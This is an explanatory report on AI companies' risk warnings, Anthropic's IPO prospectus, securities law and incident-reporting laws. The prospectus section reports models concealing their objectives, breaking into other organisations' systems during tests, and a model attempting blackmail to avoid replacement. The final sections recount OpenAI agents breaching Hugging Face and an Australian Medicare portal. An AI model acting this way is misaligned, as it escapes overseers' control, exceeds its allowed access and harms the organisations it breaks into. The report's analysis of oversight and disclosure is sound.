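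Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The researchers also adjusted their results because, with many hypotheses tested, some would appear to succeed by luck.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
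| AI can cause immediate harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, unclear after adjustment |
| Immediate harm is likely (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36, unclear after adjustment | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Immediate harm would matter (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline after adjustment | +0.11, no clear effect |

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, which is some evidence that such warnings distract from those harms. This didn't replicate in the larger Study 3, and several of the other effects went the opposite way. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

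The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. They can't show how newspapers divide their pages, how legislatures use their time or what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Shoker's complaint is largely about such institutions, so Hoes and Gilardi haven't refuted it. To test it, researchers could count how often legislators discussed military AI before and after the September warnings.

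### The investors and the 16 per cent

Amodei's second essay on pacing and the six-week training delay came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* records that the shares rose that day from $91.88 to $106.45. Several other things were also pushing the price up, so the rise is weaker evidence that investors reward warnings than it appears.

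The largest complication was that MSCI, which compiles lists of shares called indexes, had said about ten days earlier that it would add Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that copy MSCI's indexes therefore had to buy the shares, whatever their managers thought of the essay (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains the rule). Other traders could buy first, hoping to sell to the funds at a higher price.

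The shares were also climbing before the essay appeared. They gained 24 per cent between a low of $73.85 on 25 November and the close on Friday the 27th. They rose about 11 per cent on the Friday alone, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions other good news on the Monday, namely reports of a coming announcement about encryption and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Shares in security companies rose too, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1 per cent and Cloudflare up 11.8 per cent (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026). The wider market explains little of Anthropic's rise, since the Nasdaq Composite gained only 1.45 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

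The price rise can't show whether the essay helped or hurt. Investors already knew about most or all of the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had mentioned one of more than a month. Purchases by index funds could also have hidden a fall that the essay would otherwise have caused, so Tech Trenches goes too far in concluding that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". MarketBeat listed the delay as negative news.

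Tech Trenches also points to the timing of the warnings. Three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote a warning about AI that builds itself. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new model. The blog says it can't prove that anyone timed the warnings. The pattern is also weaker than it looks. If a company had one launch or financing event a month, evenly spaced, about three-quarters of days would fall within eleven days of one, so most warnings would come near one by chance.

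The November essay came too late to help Anthropic sell shares in its public offering, though a high share price still mattered to existing holders, who might be able to sell up to 303 million previously restricted securities from 15 December. The September essay fits the claim better. Rolfes thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies went public. But Altman said at the same time that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, as Olson notes, and some of Anthropic's own investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Karpf makes the more modest point that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That is a point about his priorities, and it would be true even if the warnings had cost Anthropic money.

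### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic has made enemies, which supports Alexander's third reason, that the plot would be foolish. Trump called the danger a hoax, and Sacks has accused the company of scheming since May 2025. Alberto reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance.

The warnings haven't won over everyone who fears AI, either. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement Amodei signed, says Anthropic is not a safe lab. In October Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, with a list of costly choices that included delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, though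 he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable.

If the leaders hoped that frankness would make people trust them, it hasn't yet. In a CNBC poll reported in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they didn't trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly. More than two-thirds also said this of Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, so optimism hadn't earned young people's trust either. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* blames the industry's poor image on its leaders' talk of extinction, as well as on scams, job losses and pollution from data centres.

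A Reuters/Ipsos poll finished on 20 September, soon after the loudest warnings. It found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was harming society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, a change that small could be chance. The poll showed much clearer support for slowing AI down, which 55 per cent thought would be good and 13 per cent thought would be bad.

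Extinction may not be the best argument for someone who wants new rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A company that only wanted to frighten the public into supporting regulation would do better to start with those harms, though Amodei does warn about jobs as well.

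These studies and polls don't show whether a company's warnings help sell its product. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same product with and without a warning from its maker, then ask whether they trusted the company, would buy the product and wanted stricter rules. In the Harvard survey, no company gave the warning, and Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines.

The hostility is real, but it didn't stop Anthropic from completing a record share sale, and a company can adopt a strategy that later proves foolish. The hostility makes it unlikely that the warnings are purely a sales plot, though the leaders may still weigh commercial interests in deciding when and how to speak. Market protection is the best supported of the four claims, because the leaders have published proposals that could burden challengers more than themselves. Advertising is a plausible motive for warnings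 about saleable skills, such as finding security flaws, but it doesn't explain talk about extinction well. The best experiments are evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals. There is no good evidence yet that investors reward the warnings.

### When a sincere warning takes the place of action

Kokotajlo makes a different charge. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up", when they could use that will to do some good. On this account, people who might have demanded binding limits hear a chief executive agree with them, see him invite some evaluators in, and conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. This could happen even if the leaders weren't exaggerating the danger or profiting from their warnings.

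Olson likewise thinks Amodei's warning was too weak. If he truly agreed with Coxon, she argues, he would halt research on AI that builds its own successors. Leading biologists did something similar in 1974, when they called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the hazards. She adds that Anthropic could still be extremely valuable if it focused on helping businesses use the models it already has. Anthropic has since moved slightly toward such a halt by delaying one training run and promising to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

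If Kokotajlo's charge is right, public pressure should fade once the companies have spoken. It hadn't faded by 20 September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Nobody in Congress had sponsored a bill for Amodei's speed limit by the end of November, which fits his charge. But with Trump opposed to new rules, there might have been no bill however the companies had behaved.

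## What must they tell investors?

Amodei chooses what to say about AI's dangers in his essays. But when Anthropic offered shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, American securities law governed much of what the company had to say about them, and investors could sue if it left out something important.

### What goes into a prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires the company to list risk factors, the material things that make the investment speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the business or its shares. The prospectus therefore describes a danger to the public as a danger to the company, even if the public would suffer far more.

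A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. When an event may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion easily meets this test, since the expected loss is $150 billion.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the filing misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The chief executive must sign the filing and is personally liable for errors unless he can show he investigated with reasonable care. Buyers can recover no more than the offering price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so the total limit is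 about $81 billion.

An unnecessary warning does a company very little harm by comparison, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. A long risk section is therefore weak evidence that the executives are worried.

### Interviews, posts and silence

Investors also listen to what a chief executive says in interviews, posts and speeches. The main law on such statements is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. Part (b) forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths. Someone suing under this rule must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, which buyers suing under Section 11 don't have to show.

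In April 2024 the Supreme Court decided whether silence alone can violate part (b). Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored fuel oil, including high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. The company's filings did not discuss how the limit might affect demand. In February 2018 it disclosed that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued.

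The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* that a pure omission is not fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to him telling them he had dessert. She added that Section 11 does create liability for leaving out information that a prospectus must include.

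Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor relies on it. But a company that keeps praising its own safety can lose this protection. In 2012 a federal judge let shareholders sue Massey Energy over its safety claims, two years after an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker hides facts that undercut it. A chief executive who says he believes a model is safe could be liable if he hides the fact that his own testers told him otherwise.

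In 1995, Congress generally barred investors from suing a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law doesn't protect forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic was making such an offering in 2026, so it couldn't rely on the protection available to Alphabet and Nvidia.

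A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept this from the public. Alphabet had already warned investors that such flaws could hurt its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

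The imaginary company whose model can break into well-defended systems shows how these rules fit together.

| What the chief executive does | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Gives an interview and doesn't mention the test | Not fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), after *Macquarie* |
| Leaves the test out of a prospectus | Buyers can sue under Section 11 if the result is material and the rules required it |
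| Says the model passed its tests, but omits this one | A half-truth, which can be fraud |
| Says the company takes safety seriously | Usually too vague to sue over |
| Forecasts that the model will be safe by October | Protected if he adds specific warnings, except in a first share sale |
| Warns that a model might one day break into a company, after one already has | Can mislead investors, as in the Google+ case |

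### Publicity before the sale

A company may not offer its shares before it files the prospectus, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Congress wanted investors to base their decisions on the prospectus rather than on publicity. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google's share sale, and the company added the text to its prospectus.

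The rules do allow a short factual notice. Anthropic (2026) used one on 1 June to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft, without giving a price or number of shares. Companies may also sound out large institutions privately. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from potential investors in San Francisco before the public could read the prospectus.

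None of this stopped Amodei from talking about danger. His September essay appeared 44 days before the public filing, and an SEC rule exempts most statements made more than 30 days before a filing if they don't mention the offering. The prospectus contains Anthropic's longest list of dangers, but *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment on it when a columnist asked, citing the quiet-period rules. Those rules allow ordinary factual answers, but Anthropic's caution is understandable because regulators might see an interview about the prospectus as part of the sales effort.

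### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It added that people had raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

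Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It said that its ability to measure whether the models do what it intends "may decline as a result". Even a candid chief executive can't tell investors about anything the models hide from the company.

Some disclosures concern events that have already happened. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, one more than Anthropic had announced in July. One found a password, became an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

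News outlets disagree about whether Anthropic's warning treated blackmail as something that has already happened. Mills writes that Anthropic acknowledged behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own. IBTimes UK reports that the warning was about future systems and that the company did not say Claude behaves this way now. Mills's account fits better with tests Anthropic published in May 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. After the Google+ case, a company would be unwise to describe behaviour it has already observed as only a future possibility.

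The passage on insurance may be the most useful to people who will never own the shares. Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (quoted in full in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company might then have to pay claims itself, at its investors' expense, and there might not be enough money to compensate victims.

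Anthropic also listed its outspokenness as a risk. It wrote that its policy positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment over government contracts and visas for its staff. Anthropic did not name Trump, and said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

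That warning gives Amodei some freedom, because someone who bought shares after reading it would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the political risk of his speeches. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Shareholders can sue a company for disclosing too little, while people injured by its product can use what it disclosed to prove that it knew of the danger. A lawyer trying to guard against both kinds of lawsuit would mention every risk but avoid describing any too vividly.

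### Did investors mind?

The warnings did not deter many buyers. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that it sold 980 million at $83 on 18 November, raising $81 billion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives the same price and valuation. The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*.

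SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June, or $86.25 billion after its banks sold additional shares (Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). Anthropic's banks also have the option to sell more shares, which could raise its total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also raised $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*).

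Strong demand for the shares is weak evidence of what investors think of the danger. Buyers may have thought extinction unlikely, or skipped the warning about it. They could also have taken the warning seriously and bought anyway, because human extinction would make every share worthless. The warning therefore doesn't help someone choose between Anthropic and a supermarket chain, unless he thinks his money would make the catastrophe more likely.

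### Frank or muted?

Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of share sales and says that no company in modern times had gone to "such existential extremes". Their content is much more unusual than their length. She counted 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Facebook, now Meta. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose risk factors did not include the end of civilisation, used 50,400.

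Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as mostly routine, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

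The two readings are compatible, because Mills compares the prospectus with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. In his September essay, Amodei gave a time frame for his warning about a swarm of agents and asked the industry to slow down. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the corresponding passage of the prospectus warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. The passage gives no time frame, and it presents new regulation as a risk, although Amodei had been asking for new rules since June.

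The larger difference concerns AI that builds better AI, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes such AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build it. Anthropic also acknowledged there that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). An investor could reasonably conclude that the company intends to do what its chief executive most wants to restrain. Amodei answers that the whole industry must slow down together. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic commits itself only to embedded evaluators and leaves the rest of the pacing plan to industry-wide agreement.

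Amodei's statement on the day of the listing was less conditional. He wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and under human control, and promised not to bend to business or political pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the draft prospectus had stressed the need to keep releasing new models to stay competitive. Anthropic may be able to do both, but an investor who read only the statement and one who read only the draft prospectus would have very different ideas of what happens when safety and competition conflict.

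The law partly explains the muted tone. Item 105 requires companies to describe harm to their business, and a precise forecast in an initial public offering has no special legal protection. But Section 11 penalizes companies for warning too little, not too much, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote so little about extinction in such a long prospectus. Anthropic may have wanted to look like a normal company, as Mowshowitz suggests, or feared that accident victims would quote the prospectus in court. Neither motive would mean that it hid Amodei's opinion from investors, since he had given it on national television six weeks earlier.

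### SpaceX, Alphabet and OpenAI

SpaceX owns xAI, so its June prospectus was the first from a company that trains frontier models. According to Boston 25 News, it devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, at most about 15 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic. SpaceX also warned that Musk's public statements could help or harm its business and share price. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to take its warnings to existential extremes, SpaceX did not warn of human extinction in similar terms, even though Musk had done so in public. SpaceX might reply that rockets and satellites matter more to its investors, but extinction would kill those investors too, so it is no less important to them.

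Alphabet's case is similar. About eight months after Hassabis signed the extinction statement, the company filed an annual report warning that generative AI could produce harmful content, inaccuracies and discrimination, and lead to problems with copyright, privacy and security. The report did not warn of extinction. Because a large company has other sources of income, it can more easily treat AI as one hazard among many. Investors may therefore learn least about catastrophic risk from the companies best able to pay for the research.

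OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It has put off its share sale until 2027, and Altman said this was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Until then it can raise billions from private investors without publishing a list of risk factors, although it still may not defraud them. When it files, its prospectus will show whether Anthropic has set a standard. OpenAI's lawyers will also have to decide how to present Altman's rejection of any catastrophic risk to prospective investors.

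### Risks that fall on everyone else

A prospectus can be complete and still leave out most of the harm a company might do. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $3 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the public is $30 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, their expected loss is at most $15 billion. It would probably be much less, because victims would have to prove whose model had harmed them. If they recovered a tenth of the damage, the company would pay $300 billion, and shareholders' expected loss would be $3 billion. That is 0.2 per cent of the company's value, which an investor could sensibly ignore.

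Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants companies like Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm their products could do to everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed and what remedies exist. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. In the new statement, a company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

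Anthropic already has a similar legal duty. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public and the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

His proposal has two weaknesses. Many of the harms in his register came from other organisations' systems, so Anthropic could answer for only some of them. And companies take a prospectus seriously because buyers can sue over it. Without that liability, a public statement might become promotional, but with it, the statement might become another 94 pages about what "could" or "may" happen. Requiring specific facts would help more than requiring a particular tone. A company could have to report how many times its models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, or how much insurance it has.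 The statement would also need to cover catastrophic risk, since Chakravorti's examples are mostly harms that have already happened to individuals.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most large companies disclose much less about AI than Anthropic does. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked each result.

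They found that 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks. They estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none, give or take about eight percentage points. Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power, or competition that pushes companies to neglect safety. Specialists in the team's earlier Delphi study had rated all three among the most severe risks.

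The developers of general-purpose AI did little better. Of those in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample, drawn up in December 2025, did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither had listed its shares by then. Adding Anthropic's prospectus would raise the misalignment figure somewhat.

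These figures show how little an outsider can learn from what companies choose to publish. They don't measure how safely companies behave, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues want every company to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those most relevant to its industry, and to say what it is doing about each. They cite a precedent from climate policy. When Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European ones. The chance of losing control of an AI is much harder to measure than emissions, so reports on AI would probably have to start with incidents and test results.

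## What must they tell governments and the public when something goes wrong?

An AI company's models can misbehave long after the company publishes its prospectus. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report some kinds of failure to officials. The break-ins of 2026 showed that the American laws leave out a lot.

### Who has to report, and how fast

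California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which only the most powerful models need. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it
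- summarise their risk assessments in a public report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a private summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

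SB 53 also limits what a chief executive can say on the company's behalf. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a chief executive sincerely calls a model harmless without having asked the testers, the statement may not be reasonable. The ban also covers exaggeration, so a company that invented a danger to impress customers would be breaking the law. It doesn't cover silence, which leaves much the same gap that the *Macquarie* ruling left in securities law.

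New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the company concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

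Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Neither of the other two states requires this.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

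| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

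New York originally planned penalties ten times as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A European fine could still be far larger, since 3 per cent of $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and this leads to death or injury.
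2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The statutes set the bar for a catastrophe far below extinction, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

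Only the fourth covers a near miss. American aviation rules are broader, because they make airlines report events such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls even when everyone lands safely. New York's original bill came closer to this. It would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The public may learn little even about incidents that qualify. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each will publish an anonymised annual summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, that will show roughly how many incidents there were but not which companies were responsible. In January, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and called it "foundational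 but limited".

Neither state's law requires the company to tell the victim. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap well, because they mostly place duties on the organisation that held the data, which in these cases is the one the model broke into.

### Two break-ins at two speeds

OpenAI's handling of its two most prominent break-ins was very different.

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare portal |
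|---|---|---|
| The break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned that OpenAI's models did it | 21 July, from OpenAI | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Days between knowing and telling the victim | 1 | At least 29 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The agents took four private code repositories. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, Hugging Face had warned the public of a breach the week before OpenAI's announcement but hadn't said whose agent was responsible.

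Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, gives a less flattering account, in which OpenAI knew nothing of the hack until Hugging Face told it weeks later. "Weeks" seems too long, since OpenAI made its announcement ten days after the break-in began. Who noticed first still matters, because if it was Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring had missed an attack by its own models.

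Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to share its complete records of the agent so that independent researchers could investigate. OpenAI promised a technical report and delivered a detailed one a month later, but it had decided what the report included.

Lawyers could argue about whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this break-in to California. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents got round OpenAI's controls during a test meant to measure their hacking skill, not to provoke them into deceiving OpenAI. But OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment isn't deceiving the company that runs it. Any report it filed is confidential. The EU code fits this case better because it sets a deadline for reporting security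 breaches.

The Medicare break-in was a much smaller matter, and OpenAI handled it worse. An internal agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It retrieved some data that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach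 to 18 July, but the documents place it in June.)

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". That would be a good reason to delay a public statement, but it is a poor reason for not telling the agency, which could have checked for itself. After receiving the email, the agency took five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal. For the four weeks before the email, a flaw that OpenAI knew about went unfixed on a government server.

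The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how OpenAI had made contact. He said Sam Altman had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). His government set up an inquiry that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), and the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive".

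Australia's officials were slow too, and the agency took nine days to get the news to Albanese's office. On 18 September its head of information security proposed asking OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since his staff were still checking what the agent had done. But his proposal shows that telling a government is separate from telling the public, and that a government may want to delay public disclosure.

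The new state laws would have changed very little. The breach injured nobody and, as far as the published accounts show, didn't involve deceiving OpenAI, so it probably falls outside all four definitions. If it had counted, and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California, two weeks before it wrote to anyone in Australia. Those reports would have gone to officials in the two states rather than to the people who run the portal.

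### The nineteen cases

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI set out its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The rules cover models that break instructions or safety limits and models that pursue the wrong goals. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", often because it had waited to put several cases in one report (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

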